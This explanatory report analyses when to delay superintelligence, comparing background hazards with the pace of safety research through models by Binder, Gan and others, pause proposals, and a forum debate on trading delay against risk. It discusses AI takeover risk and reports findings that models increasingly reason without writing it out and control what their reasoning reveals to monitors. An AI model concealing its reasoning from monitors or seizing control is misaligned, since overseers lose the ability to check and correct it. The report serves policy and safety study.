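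The dangerous period therefore starts sooner, and governments have less time to notice a threat and respond. A superintelligence might eventually end the danger, but according to the essay, it could do so only by taking control of the world. The biological risk is lowest if AI that controls everything arrives very soon after AI that speeds up biology, but that would leave little time for alignment.

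The essay grants that the world of 2036 with AI may be no more dangerous than the world of 2126 without it. Total risk could then fall, for the reason Trammell and Aschenbrenner give. Suppose the biological hazard rises steadily from zero to 0.2% a year over a century's worth of progress. The cumulative risk is about 10% if that progress takes a hundred years and 1% if it takes ten.

Commenters note that AI can also speed up defence. One points to software security, where defenders with even a short lead can use a powerful model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Another replies that biology may not favour defenders in the same way, and that the world is poorly prepared for a pandemic. A third suggests steering AI towards monitoring and early warning, rather than only deciding whether to accelerate it.

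Much depends on what happens after the ten years. Suppose that vaccines, monitoring and treaties halve the biological hazard every twenty years on the calendar, however fast the science moves. If nothing else ends the danger, the cumulative risk is:

| A century of biology takes | Risk during that time | Risk afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| 10 years | 0.008 | 0.041 | 0.049 |

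The rapid decade itself carries less risk than the slow century, but it leaves humanity with very dangerous knowledge and only ten years of preparation, so the total risk is three times that of the slow path. If a safe superintelligence ends the danger as soon as the decade is over, the total falls to 0.008, half that of the slow path. People who share the same correct view of the biology can therefore still disagree about whether to hurry.

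A delay's effect on *b* depends on what it stops. Pausing all AI progress also postpones dangerous advances in biology, but postponing only superintelligence while less capable systems continue to speed up science could keep humanity at the most dangerous level of technology for longer.

### What a year of delay costs now

Even without AI's effect on biology, a century average may be a poor guide to the risk in the next few years. In the discussion under Aschenbrenner's draft, a forum user called riceissa estimated that if growth stopped, Ord's roughly 19% risk for the century might drop to between 0.3% and 4%, because nobody would invent new dangers. Trammell replied in May 2020 that Ord's figure did not describe the current hazard. Most of the 19% comes from developments that Ord expects later in the century.

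For illustration, Trammell supposed a current hazard of 1% per century, mostly from threats such as existing nuclear weapons and climate instability. Stopping growth might lower that to 0.8%. At 1% per century, or about 0.01% a year, a year of waiting would carry a tenth of the risk it does in Denkenberger's example, at least at first.

If the *b* in the break-even rises by 2% a year, the rate at which the hazard first grows in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, it has to start at about 0.03% a year to reach Ord's total of 9% for non-AI risks over a hundred years. By the end of that period it is 0.22% a year.

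| Length of delay | Risk added if *b* is constant | Risk added if *b* rises | Rising *b* at the end of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.09 points | 0.03 points | 0.03% a year |
| 10 years | 0.94 points | 0.33 points | 0.04% a year |
| 25 years | 2.3 points | 0.95 points | 0.05% a year |
| 50 years | 4.6 points | 2.5 points | 0.08% a year |
| 100 years | 9.0 points | 9.0 points | 0.22% a year |

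A ten-year delay adds about a third of the background risk calculated from the average *b*. From year 58 onwards, each extra year adds more risk than the average, and if *b* keeps rising, a delay of over a century adds more total risk than a calculation using the average would show.

With a 10% AI risk, research now has to remove only 0.27% of that risk in a year to justify waiting, compared with 0.85% under a constant *b*. The change matters most if safety research is slow. If research removes 1% of the remaining risk a year, the best wait in Binder's model grows from 15 years to 43, and the improvement in humanity's chances grows from 0.1 percentage points to 1.6. If research removes 10% a year, the best wait grows only from 24 years to 29.

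Faster science could quickly use up this advantage. If less capable AI compresses the century's whole rise in *b* into ten years while superintelligence is delayed, those ten years lower the chance of survival by 0.94 percentage points, the same as with a constant *b*. By then *b* is 0.22% a year. If the AI risk is still 10%, research has to remove about 2% of that risk each year to justify further delay.

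## What a month of safety research buys: Gan's 2026 model

Binder's model treats the arrival of superintelligence as a single launch that either goes well or doesn't. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, instead spreads the danger over the months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. A lab that pauses partway through still has powerful AI running in its data centres, so waiting exposes humanity to risk from AI as well as to the background hazard.

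The model follows one leading lab over a period that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and lasts 18 months at full speed. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The lab's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the lab uses half of it for capability research (which produces stronger models), 45% for serving customers and 5% for safety research.

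Both running AI and improving it are dangerous. The longer a model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model adds a danger that depends on the size of the advance, however long it takes. A pause removes the danger of training, but running the current model is still dangerous.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which scales both dangers down:

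monthly AI hazard = (danger of running AI + danger of improving it) × e^(−*S*)

Raising *S* by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, halves the hazard. Knowledge gained now also protects against future models, so an early month of research can be very valuable.

### The value of a month

Let *g* be the amount that a month of research adds to *S*, *H* the remaining cumulative AI hazard, and *w* the monthly hazard of staying with the current AI. (Gan uses different letters.) As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a cumulative hazard of *H* means that the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

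Suppose the lab pauses for a small fraction of a month, *d*, and then picks up its old schedule where it left off. The pause adds *wd* of hazard. It also adds *gd* to the stock of knowledge, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−*gd*). For a short pause this is about 1 − *gd*, so the later hazard falls by *gHd*. The net saving per month of pause is

*V* = *gH* − *w*

In Gan's main scenario, *g* is 0.0861, so a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. At the start, *H* is 1.386, equivalent to a 75% chance of catastrophe, and *w* is 0.0024. The value of a month is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or 0.117. Pausing for one month at the start therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 72%.

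Later pauses are worth less:

| Pause begins in month | AI hazard still ahead, *H* | Hazard removed per month, *gH* | Hazard of standing still, *w* | Net saving, *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 15.9 | 0.94 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

A pause after month 15.9 raises total risk, and this is one of the worst times for a lab to stop. By then the current AI is itself dangerous, and safety research has less future danger left to reduce.

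The turning point depends slightly on what the lab does during the pause. If the lab shifts its capability compute into safety research, it learns 2.16 times as fast as usual, and pausing is worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, it learns at half the usual speed, by studying the models already in use, and pausing stops being worthwhile at month 14.8.

Not everyone agrees that extra time is most valuable early. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, wants most of the slowing to come late, when smarter AIs can help with safety research. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives this as one reason to prefer a limit on risk to a fixed limit on computing power.

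Gan tested the idea with a 12-month pause. Even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, starting the pause immediately is best. If half of what researchers learn also becomes useless as AI advances, the best time to start is month 9.2. Waiting until then cuts the risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause. The AI Futures Project could therefore be right about the best date, but the date may not matter very much as long as the lab does not wait too long.

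### Where the 8.3% comes from

Gan derived the figure of 8.3% a month from two illustrative numbers. The AI Futures Project supposed "for the sake of example" that developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It also supposed that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.

Gan treats the second number, a 40% risk, as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share and computing power held constant. That risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511. The year of waiting accounts for 0.018 of it, so research has to lower the remaining hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, or by 8.3% a month for a year.

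The weak point is treating the effect of a risk cap as the effect of a year of research. The AI Futures Project expects a cap to lower risk in several other ways, such as by pushing companies to use safer designs, monitor more heavily and withdraw models that misbehave. If those measures account for half of the improvement, a month of research is worth much less than 8.3%.

The rate is also much faster than in earlier models. It removes 64% of the remaining hazard in a year, compared with 10% in Binder's illustration. Part of the difference may be real, because Gan's period begins when AI can already do much of the research. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan calls this a reason for optimism, but says it doesn't give regulators a number they can rely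 on.

### Background hazard, lower risks and weaker research

Gan leaves out nuclear war, pandemics and all other non-AI dangers. Adding them only changes the loss from a month of waiting from *w* to *w* + *b*. Ord's estimates give a *b* of about 0.00008 a month, and the value of a month at the start is about 1,500 times as large. With *b* included, pausing stops being worthwhile roughly an hour sooner.

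Background risk would cancel the value of that first month if *b* were about 0.117 a month. At that rate, humanity would have a one-in-four chance of surviving a year without superintelligence.

An estimate of 75% for AI risk is arguably very high. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. The next table scales all the AI hazards down to match lower full-speed risks and adds Ord's *b*. It shows how many percentage points of total risk a short pause at the start removes per month if research is as productive as Gan assumes, a tenth as productive, or a hundredth as productive.

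| AI risk at full speed | Gan's productivity | A tenth of it | A hundredth of it | Break-even research pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.9 points | 0.24 points | −0.03 points | 0.18% a month |
| 10% | 0.79 points | 0.06 points | −0.02 points | 0.24% a month |
| 5% | 0.40 points | 0.03 points | −0.01 points | 0.32% a month |

Someone who sees only a 5% chance of AI catastrophe should still want a pause at the start, unless safety research is about 27 times less productive than Gan assumes. But the margin is smaller than the first calculation suggests. If research moves at a tenth of the assumed pace, a month's pause lowers the risk by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

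Background hazard also becomes significant when AI risk is low, rising from 3% of the harm from waiting when the full-speed risk is 75% to nearly half when that risk is 5%. The break-even pace for a 10% risk is 2.9% a year, more than three times the 0.85% that Binder's formula gives with Ord's figures. Most of the difference comes from the danger of AI already in use, which Binder's model leaves out.

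### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Proposals to slow AI down became much more specific in 2026. After more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on pacing AI, the AI Futures Project set out four options for domestic regulation:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models
- a requirement to spend, say, 70% of computing power on customers and 25% on published safety research
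- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research
- a cap on risk, such as 1% existential risk per company per month.

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a milder measure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As part of a legislative package, companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor.

At Ord's *b*, a wait of that length adds about 0.02 percentage points of background risk (between 0.015 and 0.023). If AI risk is 10%, removing about a five-hundredth of it would offset that increase. During the wait, research at Binder's pace of 10% a year would remove roughly ten times as much, and research at Gan's pace would reduce AI risk to about 8%. Ten such waits, one for each new generation of models, would add only about 0.2 points of background risk.

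The greater harm from waiting may come from AI. Near the end of Gan's 18 months, the hazard while development is paused is about a thousand times Ord's *b*. A 90-day wait then could do more harm than good if the company keeps using its dangerous models for everything except building the next one. Whether the company does so would depend on what the rest of the legislation requires during the wait.

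Gan also compared several rules directly, adjusting each so that no advance in AI arrives more than 12 months late. The table gives the change in catastrophe risk from a starting level of 75%:

| Rule | Research as productive as Gan assumes | Research a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | falls 58.6 points | falls 15.3 points |
| Pause, with capability compute moved to safety | falls 54.8 points | falls 20.8 points |
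| Pause, with all compute serving customers | falls 12.3 points | falls 6.4 points |
| Cap on monthly risk | falls 10.5 points | rises 24.5 points |
| Only older models for AI research | falls 6.8 points | rises 12.1 points |

A year of delay can be worth almost 60 points or make things worse, depending on when it comes and how the lab uses it. Restricting companies to older models for research slows them most near the end, when each new model is much better than the last, so it adds time in the most dangerous months. A cap on monthly risk can backfire if research is weak, because the lab then has to slow down enormously to stay under the cap, and a low hazard that lasts for years can add up to more than a high one that lasts for weeks.

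The result probably understates the cap's benefit slightly, because Gan's simulated lab responds only by slowing down and moving the freed compute into safety. The AI Futures Project expects real companies to adopt safer designs as well. It also warns that assessors would face heavy pressure from the companies they assess.

Gan mainly asks whether a government can promise both a cap on monthly risk and a limit on delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, so Gan allows 12 months of delay on top of the original 18, for a total of 30. To meet a risk cap of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, research has to make the final AI about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger nearly six times. At the assumed productivity, with all compute used for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and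 the whole task takes 17.2. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule can satisfy both limits.

A plan that keeps them becomes possible at 69%. The lab spends the first year only on safety research, then follows its original schedule. By then computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of it and the rest can go to safety research. The plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, and customers receive 13% less service over five years than they otherwise would have.

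Some of the benefit is available without any delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that moves compute from serving customers to safety research while capability research continues on schedule. A starting risk of 75% falls to 51%, and one of 25% falls to 14%. These figures rest on the same assumed productivity of safety research, so they are not independent evidence that it works this well.

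### What supports any value of *k*

The published figures for the pace of safety research differ by more than a factor of twenty:

| Source | Assumption | Share of AI risk removed in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese | 50% risk, falling by one point a year | 2% |
| Beckstead's example, as a constant rate | risk halves in 20 years | 3.4% |
| Binder's illustration | constant rate of 10% | about 10% |
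| Gan, from the AI Futures Project's numbers | 75% falls to 40% in a year | 47% |

All four figures are guesses or illustrations, because nobody has measured the real pace. They all still exceed the 0.85% a year at which delay breaks even, given Ord's *b* and a 10% AI risk.

McAleese gives the most explicit reasoning for a number. McAleese suggests that the risk from a superintelligence might be 90% or more without any alignment work. Ord's 10% estimate assumes a great deal of future work, so the risk of launching a superintelligence in 2022 was probably between 10% and 90%, and McAleese picked 50%. Research might then reduce the risk by about one percentage point a year, which is equivalent to guessing that the alignment problem would take 50 years to solve.

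As Beckstead noted, the returns to research could fall or rise over time. McAleese adds that the number of researchers is growing, and guesses that these effects roughly cancel, so that the total benefit of research grows linearly with time.

The way risk falls over time matters a lot for long delays. If it falls by one point every year, then with Ord's *b* the best choice in Binder's model is to wait the full 50 years, which raises humanity's chance of success from 50% to 95%. If research instead removes a constant 2% of the remaining risk each year, risk falls by the same amount in the first year, but the best wait is about 120 years and the chance of success reaches only 85%. Nobody could use a few years of data to tell these two paths apart, even if they could observe the risk.

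Researchers can observe some things that ought to affect the risk, such as how easily people can tell what an AI is doing, and the recent evidence on this is discouraging. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of leading models before their release by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Developers commonly use one AI to check another's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it plans. The institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to.

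The technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Mills (2026) writes in the Axios article *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models "may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor", so the report's conclusion does not prove that AI is becoming more dangerous overall.

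In a timing model, *k* describes how risk changes when the launch is postponed, but it is hard to measure because year-to-year changes in risk also reflect the effects of stronger AI. Suppose safety researchers remove 10% of the risk each year, but each year of capability research makes the next generation 10% harder to control. An outside observer would see almost no progress and might conclude that delay is useless. A pause that stopped capability research would make the 10% reduction visible, while a delay that only postponed the final launch would not.

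Weakening oversight could also make past research less useful. Safety methods that depend on reading a model's reasoning may fail on later models that don't write it down. Gan's version in which half of all knowledge is lost by the end gives a rough idea of the effect. In that version, an immediate 12-month pause, with capability compute moved to safety, cuts the risk by 44 points instead of 60. That is still a large benefit, but both figures depend on the initial productivity Gan assumes.

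### How delay could make AI more dangerous

So far, the main harm from waiting has been exposure to existing dangers. Waiting could also make the AI that eventually arrives more dangerous, which would lower *k*, possibly below zero.

One way is through cheaper computers. McAleese worries about a hardware overhang, a large supply of cheap, powerful hardware that people could use for AI as soon as they know how. In 2022, only a few large organisations seemed likely to be able to afford to build a superintelligence. As hardware improves, smaller groups could join them, perhaps without safety teams and out of sight of regulators. In the worst case, anyone with a personal computer could build one.

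Large labs could reduce the overhang by buying as much hardware as possible and building a superintelligence first, but this gives up the time the delay was meant to provide. McAleese suggests it might be better to slow hardware progress too, so that the first organisations able to build a superintelligence are still few and visible, though chip manufacturers have strong reasons to resist. A rule that stops AI research but leaves chip production alone is the most exposed to an overhang.

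The second part of the overhang worry is that a single lab could restart after a pause with far more computing power than before, and so advance very quickly. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the lab then spends less time with each dangerous model as it advances. The same pause raises the risk if it starts at month 12.8 or later.

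This result depends on an advance being equally dangerous at any speed. If going twice as fast more than doubles the danger per month, as in some of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, a rapid restart could cancel the benefit. The lab can avoid this by returning to its original pace and using the spare compute for safety, but someone has to ensure that it does so.

The problem is larger for international agreements because they could last for years. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. At Ord's average background hazard, a ten-year delay adds about 0.9 percentage points of background existential risk, and it also lets an enormous stock of chips build up. If the agreement collapsed, both countries could use those chips to race ahead. The plan therefore includes ways to destroy the computing power built after the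 agreement, so that neither side gains by breaking it.

McAleese also lists war. Even a great-power war that humanity easily survived could end cooperation on AI and push governments to take more risks. Each year of delay adds to the chance that such a war starts before AI arrives. Suppose that chance is 1% a year and the war would double AI risk from 10% to 20%. Waiting then adds another 0.1 percentage points of risk a year, slightly more than Ord's whole background hazard, and the break-even pace of research rises from 0.85% to about 1.9% a year.

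McAleese instead sees the danger of war as a reason for governments to keep relations friendly and make agreements on AI while peace lasts. A race to superintelligence could also damage relations between great powers, so hurrying might not avoid the problem. Some changes over time could help. McAleese thinks genetic engineering might one day produce more intelligent people, who could speed up both AI and alignment research but might help alignment more, since it depends more on foresight and less on trial and error.

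McAleese thinks the strongest argument for speed is the arrival of other dangerous technologies. His estimate of the risk that alignment research removes each year is about 300 times the risk that existing dangers add on Ord's estimates, so the reason to hurry has to come from engineered pandemics and other future technologies. If superintelligence came first and went well, it could help humanity through those later transitions, but if it came last, humanity would have to survive them all unaided and then survive AI too.

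Speeding up AI so that it arrives before other dangerous technologies leaves less time for alignment. McAleese prefers to slow the other technologies, which would let AI arrive first without speeding it up. Where that is impossible, another year of AI delay might still help, but McAleese would not extend the argument to delays of centuries.

The most immediate worry is that careless developers will overtake careful ones that stop. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It thinks China would take longer than that to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using methods discovered in the United States. If China did come close, American companies could speed up again.

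The group also questions how much racing protects the American lead. American companies cannot yet stop a foreign government from stealing their models, so if they rush to build superhuman AI, China might have it almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when it matters. China might also adopt similar rules because it wants safe AI, although nobody can count on that.

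The acceptable chance of being overtaken depends on how much the pause lowers the risk from AI. In the AI Futures Project's example, a year's delay lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. If a careless rival would bring a 90% risk, the delay is worthwhile unless the rival's chance of overtaking is above 70%. But if the risk is only 10% today, a year of research lowers it to 9%, and a careless rival would bring a 20% risk, then about a 9% chance of being overtaken cancels the benefit.

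## How much risk a year is worth: a 2025 dispute over delay

Someone who cares only about humanity's survival can directly compare the risk of waiting with the risk of launching. Most people also want the medicine and wealth that a safe superintelligence might bring, so they have to decide how many percentage points of existential risk a year of delay must remove to be worthwhile. In May 2025, users of the online forum LessWrong proposed figures that differed by a factor of 500.

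They were commenting on Katja Grace's short post *Winning the power to lose* (2025), which compared the fight over AI's pace to a tussle over a steering wheel. Whoever wins, everyone shares the result, and nearly everyone wants a great future and doesn't want to die. On this view, the two sides disagree mainly about what will happen. Matthew Barnett, who places himself on the accelerationist side, replied that they often disagree about values too, such as how bad it would be to delay treatments that could have saved people's ageing parents.

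The exchange rate expresses those values, while *b*, *k* and *r* describe the facts. Separating values from facts shows how much of the dispute Grace's explanation covers.

### From 1 point to 0.002

The highest rate comes from counting deaths. Logan Riggs reasoned that about 1% of people die each year, so if superintelligence would save them, getting it a year late means losing 1% of the population. A year's delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by at least one percentage point. Michael Dickens pointed out that this holds only for someone who gives no weight to people not yet born, and Riggs agreed. The rate also depends on which living people someone cares about most. Riggs thought that a parent who cared mainly about their young children should accept a year's delay if it lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or possibly even 0.02, because young children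 rarely die.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who gives great weight to future generations, put his own rate at 0.002 percentage points if the only harm from delay is that people die in the meantime. By his figures, about 0.7% of people die each year, so his rate is about 350 times lower than it would be if he counted only people alive today. His rate rose to 0.1 points when he also counted the chance of wars, pandemics and other disruptions during the delay.

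Greenblatt guessed that the common-sense figure was also nearer 0.1 points than 1, because people care more about their children and humanity having a future than about defeating ageing. Barnett thought it was nearer 1. He pointed out that societies spend far more on healthcare than on preventing existential risk, and he took high government debt and falling birth rates as signs that people don't value the distant future very much.

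Greenblatt answered that spending on research against ageing is smaller still, so the same test would imply that people hardly mind dying of old age. He suggested starting instead from the yearly death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25%, and halving it to allow for a preference for children, which gives roughly 0.1 percentage points. Barnett replied that much ordinary medicine, including campaigns against smoking, is in effect work against ageing. Greenblatt partly accepted this. Neither had a survey that asked people directly about the trade-off, and budgets are a poor substitute because few voters have ever considered the trade-off.

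The rate can be turned into a required pace of safety research by dividing it by the AI risk:

| Reduction that a year of delay must bring | AI risk of 4% | AI risk of 10% | AI risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 25% of the risk | 10% | 5% |
| 0.1 points | 2.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 points | 0.25% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 0.002 points | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.01% |

The 4% column uses Barnett's own estimate of the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years. Leading figures in AI give higher estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists more than 10% within a decade from Anthropic's Hubinger, 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Dario Amodei.

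### Shocks that humanity survives

Almost all of Greenblatt's 0.1 points comes from a danger that the basic model leaves out. He imagined a world where at least the US government is taking strong action against misaligned AI, and this has already delayed superintelligence by many years. Each year, there is a roughly 1% chance that an outside shock, such as a nuclear war or a catastrophic pandemic, leaves worse governments in charge when AI arrives. Humanity survives the shock, so it doesn't count towards *b*, but it raises *r* later, as in the earlier example of a great-power war. At a 1% chance, the shock has to raise AI risk by an average of ten points to produce Greenblatt's 0.1.

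Greenblatt's later estimates make a ten-point rise seem plausible. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt 2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work, and at 75% if hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. A shock that moved the world from the first situation to the second would add 68 percentage points to the risk. If one shock in seven did this and the others changed nothing, the average rise would be just under ten points.

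The better the world handles AI, the more damage a shock can do. At a 7% AI risk and Ord's background hazard, research has to remove about 1.2% of the AI risk each year to justify waiting. Including Greenblatt's 0.1 percentage points for shocks raises this to 2.7%. A shock can do much less damage in a world that already faces a 75% risk because it makes almost no effort, and it might frighten governments into taking more care. Greenblatt's estimate is therefore a much stronger reason against prolonging a well-run delay indefinitely than against starting one.

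Another commenter, habryka, at first found 0.1 points far too high. He said he would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly accepted a 0.1% risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner, and guessed that society's rate was closer to 0.01 points. After Greenblatt explained the shocks, habryka agreed that the higher figure made sense for a world that was already being careful. Greenblatt agreed that governments wouldn't accept a known 0.1% risk, but noted that they seem to tolerate large nuclear dangers that they could reduce. He also suspected that people might treat speeding up AI and adding 0.1 points of risk differently from refusing a delay that would remove 0.1 points, although the trade is the same.

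### Whether five years can halve the risk

Greenblatt thought that a well-timed slowdown of five years or less could cut AI risk by about half. If a five-year slowdown lowered the risk from 20% to 10%, each year would remove an average of two percentage points. The strictest standard anyone proposed in the thread required one point per year of delay, so this slowdown would meet it.

If research continues to remove risk at this pace, about 13% of what remains each year, the exchange rate matters mainly for how long to wait. Each extra year removes less than the one before, and people with different values stop at different times:

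| Reduction that a year of delay must bring | Longest worthwhile delay if AI risk is 20% | If AI risk is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 years | none |
| 0.1 points | 24 years | 12 years |
| 0.01 points | 41 years | 29 years |
| 0.002 points | 52 years | 41 years |

At a 20% risk, then, everyone in the thread should support the first several years of delay if they accept Greenblatt's view of safety research. At Barnett's lower estimate of 4%, halving the risk over five years removes only 0.4 points a year, which fails the one-point test but easily passes the others. Someone who accepts Barnett's estimate of *r* and the rate he attributes to common sense can therefore oppose delay even if research works as well as Greenblatt expects.

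Barnett doubts that delay would reduce existential risk by more than a tiny amount, even if it were long and well timed. He thinks safety research depends on developers releasing AI, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, and a pause would interrupt that process. If research removed only 0.1% of the risk a year, a year's delay would lower a 20% risk by 0.02 percentage points, too little to justify the delay at either Barnett's common-sense rate or Greenblatt's rate of 0.1 points.

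Greenblatt answered that very fast progress would interrupt the process too. AI could go from automating AI research to far surpassing humans in less than a year, perhaps in under four months. People would then have only a few months to study AI systems capable of taking over safety research before having to rely on them, and experience with weaker models might not transfer. He proposed a slowdown only if progress looks this fast, to make the transition last at least two and a half years. Companies could keep using existing AI during that time, so the feedback Barnett values would continue.

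Greenblatt also explained why a short delay might reduce risk so much. He expected that, by default, this stage would get a few months of work, with perhaps 7% of the effort going to safety. Two extra years, with perhaps 70% of the effort going to safety, would provide about ten times as much time and ten times the share of effort for safety. He guessed that this would lower the risk of a takeover by a half or a third. The other published values for *k* are also guesses.

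His *Plans* estimates imply similarly fast progress. Going from 75% to 7% over ten years is equivalent to removing about 21% of the remaining risk each year. But the two situations also differ in political will, international cooperation and spending, so time alone can't explain the drop.

Greenblatt put the chance of extinction from AI at about 6%, close to Barnett's 4%. He multiplied an 85% chance that transformative AI arrives, a 30% chance of a takeover if it does, and a 25% chance that a takeover kills everyone. He thought a takeover would also kill or harm many people without causing extinction, so he judged that, for people now alive, a takeover would be about as bad as three-fifths of them dying.

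This lets Greenblatt test whether delay is worthwhile without counting future generations. A 30% takeover risk is then as bad as losing 18% of the people alive today. If a year of delay is as bad as losing 0.5% of them, it has to remove about one-fortieth of the takeover risk to be worthwhile. A two-year pause that halved the risk would prevent about nine times as much harm as it caused. Valuing the distant future makes Greenblatt willing to wait longer, but his support for a short, well-timed delay doesn't depend on it.

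In a separate discussion on the EA Forum, an opponent of pausing AI said they would reject five years of delay if it reduced existential risk by only 0.001 percentage points, but would seriously consider supporting a pause if it reduced the risk by ten points. These reductions equal 0.0002 and 2 points a year, and every exchange rate in the LessWrong thread falls between them. Much of the public argument is therefore about *k*, as Grace's explanation would suggest, while differences in values decide the cases where *r* is low or research is slow.

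A critic in another forum discussion raised a more general objection to the one-point rate, arguing that anyone who consistently accepted a 1% chance of extinction for each year of faster AI would more likely than not cause extinction within a century. A 1% risk taken a hundred times does give a 63% chance of extinction. But as another participant replied, humanity builds superintelligence only once, so it wouldn't make this trade repeatedly. In the example with a 20% risk, someone who waits only while each year of delay cuts the risk by at least one percentage point launches after seven years and accepts a risk of about 7.6%.

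Barnett also feared that enforcing a pause would require centralized and possibly authoritarian institutions, and leave the world less free. If this damage were permanent and severe enough, it would count as existential risk added by delay, but he did not estimate its probability. Greenblatt expected a well-timed slowdown to reduce the concentration of power, because a very fast transition would leave most people no time to notice and respond to their loss of influence.

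### If AIs inherit the future

In a longer essay on the EA Forum, Barnett challenges the usual reason for giving existential risk so much weight. Advocates of delay often begin with Bostrom's argument that losing the whole future matters far more than losing a few years of progress. Barnett thinks this argument holds for an asteroid that destroys all complex life, since nobody would be left to build a civilization, but that an AI that wiped out humanity might build one itself.

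A utilitarian who cares equally about well-being wherever it occurs can't assume that a civilization of AIs would have no value. Barnett concludes that the standard case for delay relies on a further moral assumption, a preference for the human species. He compares an AI takeover to the replacement of each human generation by the next. He says extinction would still be a disaster for the people alive at the time, but anyone who cares mainly about them must also count the lives that earlier medical progress could save.

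The timing model can include this objection. Let *v* be the value of the future after an AI takeover, as a fraction of the value of a good human future. A takeover then destroys only the remaining 1 − *v*, so *r* × (1 − *v*) takes the place of *r* in Binder's formula. A background catastrophe that leaves no successors still destroys everything. With Ord's *b* and a 10% AI risk, this gives:

| Value of an AI future compared with a human one | Share of AI risk that research must remove each year |
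|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85% |
| 50% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 9.3% |
| 100% | delay is never worthwhile |

The case for delay holds even under considerable uncertainty about whether AIs matter morally. If their civilization would be worth half as much as ours, the required pace only about doubles. *v* would have to average close to 100% to defeat the argument, and Barnett doesn't show that it does. When a commenter asked for evidence that the two civilizations would have comparable value, he replied that an AI civilization might be worth far less or far more than a human one, and that people should suspend judgment. But a decision about timing still requires averaging over those possibilities.

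Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay on the grounds that AIs may not be conscious or may pursue less valuable goals, but says that advocates rarely provide evidence for these claims. In the LessWrong thread, he described himself as a preference utilitarian, someone who wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible, and expected complex AIs to have preferences that count. Greenblatt objected that even on this view, some futures could be many orders of magnitude better than others. If so, an AI civilization could have value and still be worth only a tiny fraction of what a better transition would achieve.

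### What other supporters of speed assume

Barnett thinks saving billions of lives could justify a tiny increase in existential risk. Some other supporters of faster AI claim that it would lower the total risk, which usually means they expect *b* to be high.

An essay on the EA Forum, written 77 years after Hiroshima, calls accelerationism "the only prudent strategy" because an accident or political crisis will eventually cause a nuclear war. Its author admits that AI poses serious risks but gives no probability for either danger, offering only the opinion that nuclear war is among the most likely causes of death for a person in their mid-forties in the Northern Hemisphere.

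If that means a 20% chance over 40 years, the yearly chance of such a war is about 0.56%. If every such war permanently ended humanity's prospects, research would have to remove 5% of a 10% AI risk each year to justify waiting. If only one in ten did, research would have to remove 0.5%. Nuclear war can therefore be a leading threat to the reader's own life and still give humanity little reason to hurry AI development. One person who replied to the essay considered AI more dangerous than nuclear war and would gladly accept another decade of nuclear risk to give alignment research more time.

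Joscha Bach, a German cognitive scientist, is much more afraid of failing to build AI than of building it. According to Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach*, he told an audience in 2025 that something is certain to cause human extinction over a long enough time. Extinction is also eventually certain in Binder's model under any constant hazard, so Bach's remark implies no particular yearly rate. Bach also said runaway AI was less likely to cause human extinction than climate change, supervolcanoes or humanity's failure to act for its survival.

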